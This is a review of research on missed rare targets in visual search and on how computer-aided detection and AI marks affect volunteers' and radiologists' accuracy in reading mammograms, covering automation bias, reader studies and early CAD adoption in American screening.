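Making people search longer, so that they don't stop too soon, has mostly failed to solve the problem of missed rare targets. Becker and colleagues review experiments in which researchers delayed people's responses, split each display into two halves shown one after the other, or used an eye tracker to show people which areas they had not yet looked at. None of these methods removed the prevalence effect. Letting people correct their responses helps with hasty key presses, but not when they never saw the target or have already judged it harmless.

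A burst of frequent targets has worked better. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues interrupted a long run of simulated bags, few of which contained weapons, with a short block in which half did. After each bag in the block, they told people whether they had been right. When people went back to the ordinary bags, without feedback, they found more of the rare weapons. This was the only one of the team's seven remedies that raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017). It also raised false alarms, as a more lenient criterion would.

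Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment with 102 students, who searched for a T among Ls at a prevalence of 10%. Halfway through, some had a burst of 50 extra trials with feedback. Others had 50 extra trials, each with a target and followed by feedback, scattered among the ordinary ones. Both groups found more of the ordinary targets than they did without the extra trials, and scattering worked about as well as a single burst. False alarms did not rise, but the letters were so easy to tell apart that almost nobody made any.

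The benefit applied only to the kind of target that people had been shown. In a second experiment, people searched for a T or an O. When all the extra trials contained a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that the benefit came from where people looked first. With the extra trials, their eyes went first to shapes that resembled the target they had been seeing often, and the share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. They did not inspect more items before giving up, and they were no less likely to reject a target they had looked at.

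A fourth experiment compared extra trials with and without feedback. Detection improved either way, so Becker and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to a change in how common the target seems. Airports already insert artificial threats among real bags, which could also make threats seem more common, but these results suggest that artificial guns would do little to help screeners detect an unfamiliar explosive.

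Experimenters have also changed people's expectations by deceiving them. In Kunar and colleagues' *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), participants read simulated mammograms. When the feedback after each block exaggerated the number of cancers they had missed, they became too willing to report cancer, as Caruso and colleagues describe. A hospital that did this would mislead its own staff and recall more healthy women. Rewards don't require deception, but their effect may be too weak. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), rewarding some targets more than others helped people find the rare ones, but prevalence influenced them more than reward when the two conflicted.

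Experiments on adding a second observer have had mixed results. Pairs who searched together did no better in Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments, but a second reader reduced misses in a later study of mammograms by Kunar and colleagues. In that study, two people reading in the same room at the same time became better at telling cancers from normal tissue, while the main gain from reading separately was a smaller shift towards answering "no cancer".

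Having two radiologists read each mammogram separately reduces misses but increases false alarms. If each misses 30% of cancers, their errors are unrelated, and a woman is recalled whenever either is suspicious, together they miss only 9%. But if each also calls 20% of normal cases abnormal, together they call 36% abnormal. Their errors are also probably related. Of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic in Evans and colleagues' study, eight were also missed by at least one reader in the laboratory, so a second reader may well miss the same cancer as the first.

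## Experiments on correct, false and missing marks

A correct mark ought to counteract the prevalence effect, because it shows people where to look and makes "target" a more plausible answer. People's responses to a wrong or missing mark are harder to predict. Psychologists study these responses by simulating the aid and placing the marks themselves, so the unmarked targets need not be harder to see than the marked ones. Most of the searchers in these experiments are volunteers with no medical training.

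In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked people's eyes as they used marks to help them find a letter T among Ls. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) reported in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* that people missed unmarked targets more often than marked ones. This gap does not prove that the aid did harm, because only a comparison with unaided search can show that.

### Boxes on mammograms

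In a 2017 study, Kunar and colleagues pasted a picture of a cancer into some real mammograms of healthy breasts. In their first experiment, 24 volunteers searched without an aid. They missed 0.7% of the cancers when half the mammograms contained one and 10.2% when only 2% did, not counting slips that they noticed and corrected.

In the second experiment, 24 volunteers searched 5,000 mammograms, of which 100 contained a cancer, and also completed a short block at 50% prevalence. A red box surrounded 60 of the 100 cancers. Another 20 had a box somewhere else on the breast, and the last 20 had no box. A box also appeared on about a quarter of the healthy mammograms. The volunteers knew that the box would usually mark the cancer but could be misplaced or missing.

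| Cancers missed | 2% prevalence | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mark | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Misplaced mark | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| No mark | 25.8% | 1.7% |
| No aid (first experiment) | 10.2% | 0.7% |

At 2% prevalence, people missed about half as many correctly marked cancers as they did without an aid, but two and a half times as many unmarked ones. Over all 100 cancers, they missed 11.5% with the aid, slightly more than without it. The aid needed to mark about 69% of the cancers correctly to raise the hit rate, by the break-even formula given earlier (counting misplaced marks as missing), but it marked 60%. At 50% prevalence the harm almost disappeared, so a test with that many cancers would have revealed little of the problem.

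Some of the extra misses were reasonable, because people were right to demand more evidence when only about 1 in 190 of the mammograms without a box contained a cancer, compared with 1 in 50 overall. If they had kept the d′ of the unaided group and raised their criterion by the ideal amount, they would have missed about 17% of the unmarked cancers instead of 25.8%. They would also have raised fewer false alarms than they did. They called 2.0% of the healthy mammograms without a box cancerous, compared with 0.2% in the unaided group.

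More misses together with more false alarms suggest that people were looking less carefully, not just being more cautious. Their speed also suggests this, since they took 0.67 seconds on average to clear a healthy mammogram with no box, compared with 0.93 seconds in the experiment without an aid. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, also conclude that people stop searching early when the cues they see are relevant to the task. But the aided volunteers also saw five times as many mammograms at low prevalence as those in the unaided experiment, with many repeats, so practice or boredom could have made them faster and more careless.

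Oddly, people missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place than when there was no box. They pressed a key to answer and didn't have to show where the cancer was, so anyone who mistook the tissue in the box for the cancer was marked correct. That can explain only a little of the difference, because people reported cancer in just 2.8% of the healthy mammograms that had a box. Perhaps the box also made them search for longer.

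The results were different when Kunar and colleagues asked people to search for several kinds of mass, some cancerous and some benign. When masses were rare, people without an aid missed 20.0% of the cancers. People with an aid missed 3.0% of those with a correct box, 24.4% of those with a misplaced box and 16.3% of those with no box. Leaving out the box therefore doesn't seem to have made people miss more cancers than they would have unaided, but people using the aid were much more willing to report a mass. They reported one on 47% of healthy mammograms with a box and 32% of those without, compared with 13% in the unaided experiment.

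Some of their hits must therefore have been lucky guesses. Dividing each miss rate by the share of healthy mammograms that people correctly cleared roughly corrects for this. On this estimate, people failed to see 46% of the cancers when the box was misplaced, 24% when the aid drew no box and 23% when they had no aid. Misplaced boxes therefore caused the extra misses in this task, whereas missing boxes caused them in the search for a single familiar cancer. People were also more likely to misidentify a mass that lay outside the box.

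### When the marks appear

Kunar's 2022 experiments tested whether it is better to show the box with the image or after a first look. The experimenter first showed the volunteers some cancers, described their spiky appearance and had them point out the cancer in each of 12 practice mammograms. Each volunteer then judged 1,000 mammograms in each of two conditions, in separate sessions of about two hours. In each condition, 100 of the mammograms (10%) contained a cancer. Of these, 60 had a box correctly marking the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place and 20 had no box. A box also appeared at a random place on 225 of the 900 healthy mammograms. Volunteers received no feedback on their answers during the test.

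Experiment 1 compared automatic marks with optional ones. In the automatic condition, the box, if there was one, appeared with the mammogram. In the optional condition, the volunteers first answered without the aid, then chose whether to use it. If they used it, they saw the mammogram again, with any box it had, and gave a second answer.

| Experiment 1 | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
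| Automatic marks | 26% | 30% |
| Optional marks | 32% | 17% |

When the aid was optional, people asked for it on only 34% of the mammograms, so they mostly searched unaided. They lost the benefit of many correct marks but also avoided many false ones. They did not ask reliably more often when a cancer was present. When they did ask, they missed about as many cancers as with automatic marks. They were also more likely to accept a false mark, perhaps because they asked when they were already in doubt.

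These results call for some caution because Kunar discarded 14.3% of the responses as too fast or too slow. She also excluded one of the 20 volunteers, who gave most answers in one condition within a fifth of a second. Some volunteers probably pressed keys just to get through the session.

In Experiment 2, another 20 volunteers worked with both automatic marks and marks that always appeared after their first answer. Kunar encouraged them to take their time, and this time she discarded only 1.1% of the responses. With the later marks, people missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% with the automatic ones, and false alarms did not differ reliably. The improvement came from cancers with a misplaced box. When the box was correct, people missed slightly more cancers if it came later (11% instead of 6%), possibly because they were reluctant to change their first answer. The timing made no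 reliable difference for cancers without a box.

Later marks increased hits even when the box was in the wrong place. People gave their second answer in about half a second, so they were not searching the mammogram again. Kunar suggests that they assumed the aid had found something they had missed, and changed their answer to "cancer". If so, some of the extra hits came from people accepting a false mark on a mammogram that had a cancer elsewhere. A clinic that recalled a woman for the wrong spot might or might not find the real cancer.

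A simpler explanation is that people found some of these cancers on the first look, before a box elsewhere could distract them. This fits the false alarms better, since people accepted false marks on healthy mammograms about equally often in both conditions. But the experiment can't show which explanation is right, because people didn't have to show where the cancer was.

When marks appear only after a first look at the image, the main worry is that the first look will be careless. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, in which non-experts searched synthetic images for clusters of tiny calcium specks. Kunar reports that participants' eyes covered less of the image on a first look when marks would follow than in a search with no aid.

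Kunar regards her results as evidence against this worry, but both findings can be true. She compared early marks with late ones and had no condition without an aid, while Du-Crow and colleagues compared the first look with unaided search. A first look followed by marks may give a better result than a single look with marks, even if that first look is less thorough than an ordinary search. The targets also differed, and someone who hurries the first look may be more likely to miss tiny specks than a mass that is obvious once they look at it.

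People who look at less of an image do not always miss more targets. In the reader study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists looked directly at less of the breast area with the AI aid (9.5%) than without it (11.1%), but found no fewer cancers.

Drew, Guthrie and Reback also had people search for a T among Ls in 2020. In one experiment the aid's marks appeared automatically, and in another people clicked on a spot to see the aid's result for it. Kunar reports that incorrect marks did more harm at 10% prevalence than when targets were common, and that clicking reduced the harm. But Drew and colleagues compared each arrangement only with unaided search, not with the other. They also awarded points for good performance, which may have made people use the aid more than Kunar's volunteers did.

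### Telling people about the aid's mistakes

Warnings might keep people from trusting marks too much. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, ran three experiments, each with 40 volunteers. In the first, half the volunteers read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half that using the boxes incorrectly was likely to make them miss one. The wording had no effect on either kind of error.

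The second experiment used much stronger instructions. One group read that the boxes were accurate and should be used, while the other read that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored. Half the mammograms contained a cancer. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was misplaced and raised fewer false alarms when it appeared on a healthy breast, without missing more of the correctly marked cancers. In the third experiment, where 10% of the mammograms contained a cancer, the same warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

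The warnings did not help people find unboxed cancers in any experiment, which is unsurprising because they told people to ignore the boxes but not to distrust their absence. No group received neutral instructions, so some of the difference between groups may have come from urging the other group to follow the boxes. The evidence that the warning reduced misses at 50% prevalence is also statistically weak. Volunteers told to ignore the boxes still followed them to some extent, which Kunar and Watson attribute to bright boxes capturing attention. Hospitals are also unlikely to give such a warning, since they would have little reason to buy an aid and then tell staff to ignore it.

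Telling users how accurate the aid is would be more practical, and regulators have called for this kind of openness. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested this online with 645 people. Each judged 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. The aid correctly boxed 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, and about half the people using it were told the figure. Telling them made no difference to misses, but it increased false alarms at the two lower accuracy levels.

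The researchers suspect that the information made people trust the aid too much. If so, the 83% aid should have produced the largest increase in false alarms, but it produced no increase. They also suggest the opposite, that people used the aid less once they knew how often it failed. The false alarms support this, since people who knew they had a poor aid raised about as many as a separate group with no aid. But misses fell as the aid improved whether or not people knew its accuracy, which doesn't support this explanation.

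The figure, which was the share of cancers that the aid boxed, was also easy to misunderstand. Someone who read "83%" saw 58 boxes, only 10 of which were on a cancer, but might have assumed that 83% of the boxes were right.

This experiment also included a group without an aid. None of the six aided groups differed reliably from the unaided group in the share of cancers missed, although people using the 83% aid had a higher d′. With only 12 cancers per person and 44 people in the unaided group, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest benefit.

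### Location, wording and strength

A box shows both that the aid suspects something and where. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) removed the location by showing a written message beside the mammogram, which also avoided covering tissue or drawing the eye to one spot. Four groups, 152 volunteers in all, each judged 300 mammograms at 10% prevalence. The message flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy mammograms.

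| Group | Flagged mammograms | Other mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | no message |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | no message |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Overall, people raised more false alarms when the message suggested cancer and missed more cancers when it did not, so an aid can mislead without a bright box. The messages strongly shifted people's criterion but had no reliable overall effect on d′. This agrees with the early experiment that Meyer and Kuchar describe, in which only cues that gave a location improved detection accuracy.

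When the aid did not flag a mammogram, people missed more cancers if it stated the negative result explicitly than if it showed no message. An ideal user would treat "Cancer Absent" and no message the same way, since 1 in 19 of these mammograms contained a cancer in either case. The first group missed the fewest cancers without raising more false alarms, and Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that design in clinics. However, the result depends on comparing different groups of people. The second group also missed more cancers when the message said "Cancer Likely" than when there was no message, which the researchers could not explain.

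Other experiments did the reverse and gave locations without a verdict. *Errors in Visual Search*, by Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, describes work in which people made fewer errors when the experimenters highlighted the position of every item in a noisy display. These marks did not show which items were targets, but they may have led people to places they would have overlooked or helped them examine each place better. Some of the benefit of a correct mark may therefore not depend on the aid's ability to tell targets from other items.

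A mark can also show how strong the aid's evidence is. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe reported in 2017 that graded marks, which they call analog, can be more effective than yes-or-no marks. Signal detection theory predicts this advantage. However, Bartlett and McCarley's volunteers gained nothing from the extra information when they saw it as a number, so the way the aid displays it may matter.

### From volunteers to screening programmes

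These experiments provide good evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled where the marks went. It is less clear how large the effects would be in a clinic. The volunteers had only just learned what a cancer looks like, so they had little expertise for judging whether a mark was right. Kunar and Watson cite one study in which experienced radiologists relied less on marks than others did, and another in which radiologists found fewer abnormalities in unmarked areas. In Kunar's second experiment, the volunteers also gave their first answer in about 1.3 seconds, while the radiologists in the eye-tracking study took about 30 seconds per examination. Because radiologists search for longer, they may be less likely to abandon an unmarked image.

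The pasted cancers also limit the results. Kunar used the same four throughout her 2022 experiments and placed them so that people could easily recognise them once they looked at them. Her results therefore mostly concern search errors and haste. They provide little evidence about how a mark affects a radiologist who has seen something but cannot decide whether it is cancer. Her false marks also fell at random, often on unremarkable tissue. A real aid marks tissue that resembles cancer, so its false marks may be harder to reject.

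Prevalence may matter most. In Kunar's experiments, at 10% prevalence, one box in five was on a cancer, and 1 in 35 of the mammograms without a box contained one. In American screening, where about six women in 1,000 have cancer, an equally accurate aid would put only one box in 70 on a cancer, and about 1 in 620 of the mammograms without a box would contain one. Radiologists might learn to dismiss the boxes and pay even less attention to mammograms without them. If so, experiments at 10% prevalence would exaggerate both the benefit of correct marks and the false alarms caused by wrong ones, and underestimate how many unmarked cancers people miss.

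## Reader studies with radiologists

A reader study tests an aid on professionals instead of volunteers. Researchers collect old mammograms whose outcomes they know from biopsies or later screening rounds, and radiologists read them with and without the aid. Usually each radiologist reads the whole set twice, weeks or months apart, so that they remember few cases.

Cancers are far more common in the sets used for reader studies than in a clinic. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used one cancer for every healthy case. *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System*, a Japanese test of a current aid, used 40 cases, 21 of them malignant. At the American prevalence of about six in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,400 mammograms to include 21 cancers. But if the aid is good, even a set with many cancers will contain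 few that the aid left unmarked, unless the researchers deliberately look for them.

### Cancers the aid failed to mark

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) followed up a British trial of an early CAD product. In that trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without marks and did equally well on average either way. The aid had failed on only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few for the analysis they wanted, so they assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, of which the aid had correctly marked only ten.

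Twenty readers from the trial, mostly radiologists and specially trained radiographers, read the new set with the marks. They found so few cancers that Alberdi and colleagues recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the marks.

| Cancers recalled | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mark (10 cancers) | 90% | 81% |
| Marks only in the wrong place (11) | 66% | 53% |
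| No mark (9) | 46% | 21% |
| All (30) | 68% | 52% |

The unmarked cancers were hard to find even without the aid, but the aid seems to have made readers miss many more of them. Six senior readers, who were told where each cancer was, helped identify six cancers that were probably invisible on the films. Readers detected 54% of the other unmarked cancers without the aid and 33% with it.

However, readers with the aid also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, which missing marks cannot explain. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the aided group may have been stricter. If that explains the nine-point difference on marked cancers and nine points of the 25-point difference on unmarked ones, the missing marks account for the other 16 points. But the nine-point difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

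The aided readers also recalled fewer of the normal cases without marks (6% compared with 12%). If d′ had stayed the same, a criterion *c* strict enough to halve these false alarms would have reduced detection of the unmarked cancers from 46% to about 32%. So more than half of the drop to 21% could have occurred because readers demanded more evidence before recalling a case. The rest of the drop suggests that they searched less carefully or judged less well, although nine cancers are too few to separate these effects precisely.

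Alberdi and colleagues consider that readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or may have noticed something doubtful and taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. In the second case, they would have been using the software to classify findings, which its makers never intended. Data from the original trial support the second explanation, because readers who had been unsure about a normal case without the aid tended to move closer to "no recall" with it.

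In the earlier trial, where the readers had learned how far to trust the aid, at most a quarter of the cases without marks were cancers, compared with a third in the new set. Many readers apparently did not notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting.

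In 2006, Taplin and colleagues avoided the problem of unmatched groups by having the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without the aid, six months apart. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* gives the results for cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram. Detection of marked cancers hardly changed, at 82.7% without the aid and 83.1% with it, but detection of unmarked cancers fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. Most of the gap between marked and unmarked cancers existed without the aid because the unmarked ones were harder to find, and the missing marks account for about seven points of it.

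The loss was clearest for lesions that radiologists could see. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, describe Taplin's result as applying to visible lesions without calcium deposits. That fits a decision error better than a search error, although a radiologist who searches hurriedly can still miss a visible lesion.

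### Gains and losses behind an average

Overall sensitivity in Taplin's study was 63.2% without the aid and 62% with it. This small drop combines a gain of 0.4 points on cancers the aid marked with a loss of 7.3 points on those it didn't. At those rates, an aid would have to mark about 95% of cancers to leave overall sensitivity unchanged.

An average gain can hide a loss in the same way. Suppose an aid marks 90% of cancers, and radiologists using it find five percentage points more of the marked cancers but 20 points fewer of the unmarked ones. Their overall hit rate rises by 2.5 points. In a test set with 60 cancers, only six would be unmarked, too few to measure the loss reliably, so the study would probably report only the improvement.

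The aid also helps some women and harms others. In *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on the risks and benefits of these tools, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues treat this as a trade-off that designers have to consider. A screening programme might reasonably accept it if the aid helped readers find many more cancers than it caused them to miss, but the programme would need to know both numbers.

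A flat average can also mean that radiologists ignored the marks. They seem to have done so in a reader study by Cole and colleagues, which used mammograms from the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST), which enrolled women in America from 2001 to 2003. According to Health Imaging's *Evaluating CAD*, two groups of 14 and 15 radiologists each read 300 cases with and without one of two commercial CAD systems. The average AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72 with either system, which was not a statistically significant difference. The radiologists rarely changed a decision because of the marks, so there can't have been many gains and losses to cancel out. In the British trial, by contrast, readers changed about 28% of their recall decisions between the two readings, though some of those changes were surely ordinary inconsistency.

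Higher sensitivity doesn't always mean greater accuracy either. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested 19 radiologists on 120 mammograms that had originally been read as negative, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. With CAD, the radiologists identified 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, and 17 of the 19 improved. But all 19 recalled more women, and the recall rate among women without cancer rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. By the formula given earlier, d′ was about 0.50 without the aid and 0.51 with it. The marks made the radiologists more willing to recall women, but not noticeably better at choosing whom to recall. The aid marked something on 82% of the mammograms without cancer, so a mark somewhere on a mammogram was very weak evidence of cancer.

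### Which readers gain

An aid might help weaker readers most, since they have more to learn from it. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, used data from the British trial to test whether the aid's effect varied with the reader's skill. They rated each of the 50 readers by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, measured without the aid. This score is 0 for someone who recalls cancers and normal cases equally often and 1 for someone who never errs. They called a cancer difficult if at least half the readers had missed it without the aid.

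With the aid, the detection rate for the 45 easy cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 readers with lower scores, or about 32 more correct recalls out of nearly 2,000 decisions. Among the six readers with the highest scores, the rate for the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points, or about 13 fewer correct recalls out of about 90. Without the aid, these six had recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the others 29%, so the drop was larger than their original lead.

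The aid had correctly marked 82% of the easy cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones. A good reader who treated a missing mark as evidence against cancer would therefore have been led to dismiss the cancers that other readers tended to miss. But when Povyakalo and colleagues analysed correctly and incorrectly marked cancers separately, they found no statistically significant effect in either group, so the data do not establish that missing marks caused the loss.

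Another weakness is that readers picked for very high scores probably had some good luck, and will tend to do worse the next time with or without an aid. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence, because readers' scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity. But the relation was close to significant (p = 0.08), and they chose the cutoff between the two groups of readers after seeing where the effect changed direction. The finding that the aid harmed six excellent readers is best treated as a hypothesis for another study to test.

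*Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* found no sign that weaker readers gained more. Seven specialist breast radiologists and 13 trainees each read 100 sets of images, 30 of which showed a cancer. With the aid, the specialists' sensitivity rose from 81.1% to 84.3% and the trainees' from 75.4% to 77.9%. The specialists made seven more correct readings out of 210 readings of cancers, and the trainees made ten more out of 390.

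Current AI gives a larger average benefit, but it is again hard to tell which radiologists benefit. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, 18 radiologists read 240 tomosynthesis examinations with and without AI marks and scores. Their average AUC rose from 0.833 without AI to 0.863 with it. Sixteen of the 18 improved, by 0.010 to 0.088. Chance alone could have produced roughly this spread even if all 18 had truly gained the same 0.03, because the measured change for an individual radiologist had a standard error of about 0.03.

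### Deliberately wrong advice from AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave the first demonstration of automation bias with AI advice on mammograms in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). To see how radiologists respond to an aid's mistakes, they invented the mistakes instead of waiting for a real aid to make them. They had 27 radiologists assign each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from negative through benign and probably benign to highly suspicious. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

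*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group categorised correctly:

| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a study with few wrong suggestions would have found little difference between them. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists chose the right category more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time.

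The wrong suggestions did less harm than these differences imply. The radiologists never read the mammograms without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes. If a group would have been right 65% of the time unaided, for example, correct suggestions would account for about 15 points of the difference and wrong ones for the rest. A wrong category also need not affect the patient, because a radiologist who changes "benign" to "negative" still sends the woman home. After ten correct suggestions in a row, it was reasonable to give the system some weight. Even so, a drop to 19.8% is hard to explain unless many radiologists accepted categories that the image contradicted.

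In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment on brain scans, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 cases with and without AI. The AI also marked some harmless features, such as a normal widening where an artery branches. Inexperienced readers gave these falsely marked cases the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

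Experience therefore protected readers fully in the aneurysm study but only partly in the BI-RADS study. This may be because the aneurysm readers could inspect the marked place, whereas a BI-RADS category alone gives a radiologist nothing specific to check. But the aneurysm study had only three very experienced readers, and three others might have behaved differently.

These results don't show whether a wrong suggestion changes where radiologists look or only what they conclude. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) that his team planned to use eye tracking to study how radiologists reach decisions with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports another group's eye-tracking results. When the AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was negative, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also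 looked at the cancer cases for less time and with fewer fixations.

Fewer fixations suggest that radiologists cut their search short, as Alberdi and colleagues had suspected. A shorter gaze at the cancer is weaker evidence of this, since a radiologist who saw the cancer and quickly accepted the AI's result would also look at it briefly. Looking less did no harm in the eye-tracking study described earlier, probably because the AI usually directed radiologists to the right place, but it becomes harmful when the AI misses the cancer.

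### Marks on request, scores and confidence

If missing marks make radiologists less careful, one remedy is to hide each mark until the radiologist queries its location. Every image then starts without marks, so radiologists can't take their absence as reassurance. Hupse and colleagues compared this arrangement with ordinary marks in 2012. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* reports that radiologists detected malignant masses more accurately when the marks and their scores stayed hidden until queried.

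An aid used this way cannot point to places that radiologists have not looked at, so its success suggests that they had seen many of the masses they missed but were unsure about them. The result may not apply to tiny calcium specks, which are easier to overlook and which early CAD marked more reliably.

Scores should help with such doubtful cases if radiologists interpret them correctly. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists estimated the probability of cancer from an aid's result and its error rates. They took the aid's false-alarm rate into account when the result was positive but not when it was negative.

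This was less of a mistake than it sounds. If an aid marks 90% of cancers and its false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 30%, a mark multiplies the odds of cancer by three instead of nine. The absence of a mark is affected much less, dividing the odds by seven instead of nine. After a negative verdict, radiologists therefore mainly need to know how many cancers the aid misses.

An aid can also make radiologists more certain without changing their answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainees why they had revised a reading after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and sometimes because they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A change in confidence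 alone does not affect sensitivity or specificity in a reader study, but in a clinic a radiologist who feels surer of a negative reading may be less likely to ask a colleague for a second look.

Researchers also need to decide what counts as being misled. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainees numerical risk estimates and written interpretations, some of them deliberately wrong. It grouped BI-RADS categories by what would happen to the patient, so that a harmless switch from "benign" to "negative" did not count as an error. But it recorded automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong one, even though some trainees would have made the same mistake unaided. Only the increase over their unaided error rate can be attributed to the AI.

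### Effects of the test setting

Alberdi and colleagues point out that the group with an aid and the group without one read the same cases, so the high share of cancers in a test set cannot by itself explain why radiologists do worse with the aid. But it can change the size of the difference. If radiologists respond to prevalence as Kunar and colleagues' volunteers did, reader studies underestimate how many unmarked cancers radiologists miss in a clinic.

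The aid's error rate probably has the opposite effect. Alberdi and colleagues chose cases so that the aid failed on two-thirds of the cancers, and did not warn the readers. Dratsch and colleagues made all the early suggestions correct, then made nearly a third of the later ones wrong. Both studies show how people respond when an aid is much worse than they have reason to expect. That could happen in practice if a hospital changed its scanners or screened a different population, but it is not typical.

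Invented errors may also be easier or harder to resist than real ones. Real aids tend to miss the cancers that people also find hard to detect, as the British trial showed, so a radiologist may have only a faint suspicion that a negative result is wrong. An invented error on an obvious cancer should be easier to catch. If Dratsch's wrong suggestions were often implausible, radiologists might do even worse with real errors that look reasonable.

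Radiologists also know they are taking a test and that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. Alberdi and colleagues cite a comparison in which mammographers' accuracy on a test set was only weakly related to their accuracy in the clinic. This is a particular problem for studies of which radiologists benefit from an aid, because those studies sort radiologists by their test scores. A hospital that gave an aid only to its low scorers might not be giving it to the radiologists who miss the most cancers at work.

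## Early computer-aided detection in routine mammography

Records of everyday screening cover hundreds of thousands of mammograms and avoid the artificial conditions of a reader study. But each American clinic decided whether and when to buy early CAD, so clinics with the software may have differed from those without it in their patients, their radiologists or the years their records covered.

### How CAD spread in the United States

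The FDA approved the first CAD product for mammography in 1998, after promising results on test sets, but clinics were slow to adopt it. As Lehman and colleagues recount, radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Congress then made Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pay for CAD, and Medicare raised the payment in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

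In an editorial partly reprinted in The Hospitalist's *Benefit of Second "Pair of Eyes" Small* (2011), the biostatistician Donald Berry explained why CAD was popular. Manufacturers built it into the digital mammography machines that clinics were already buying, and Medicare paid $16.50 for each use in 2008. Radiologists also found the marks comforting and could cite them in their defence if a patient sued. These reasons would apply even if CAD did not find more cancers. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

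### A second look with the marks on

Much of the favourable evidence came from sequential reading, in which the radiologist records one decision before switching on the marks and another afterwards. Researchers credit the aid with any cancer the radiologist identifies only in the second decision. Because the same radiologist makes both decisions about the same woman, differences between clinics cannot distort the comparison.

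Freer and Ulissey used this method in 2001 with 12,860 women at a breast centre in Texas. The radiologists found 41 cancers without the marks and eight more with them, an increase of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. The radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, but the extra recalls were about as productive as the ordinary ones, with one cancer for about every 19 recalls compared with one for about every 20.

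With only eight additional cancers, the true gain could have been anywhere from 8% to 40%. *Screening mammograms* (2006), a larger study, compared radiologists' detection before and after they saw the marks and reported a smaller gain of 7.6%, or eight cancers on top of 105.

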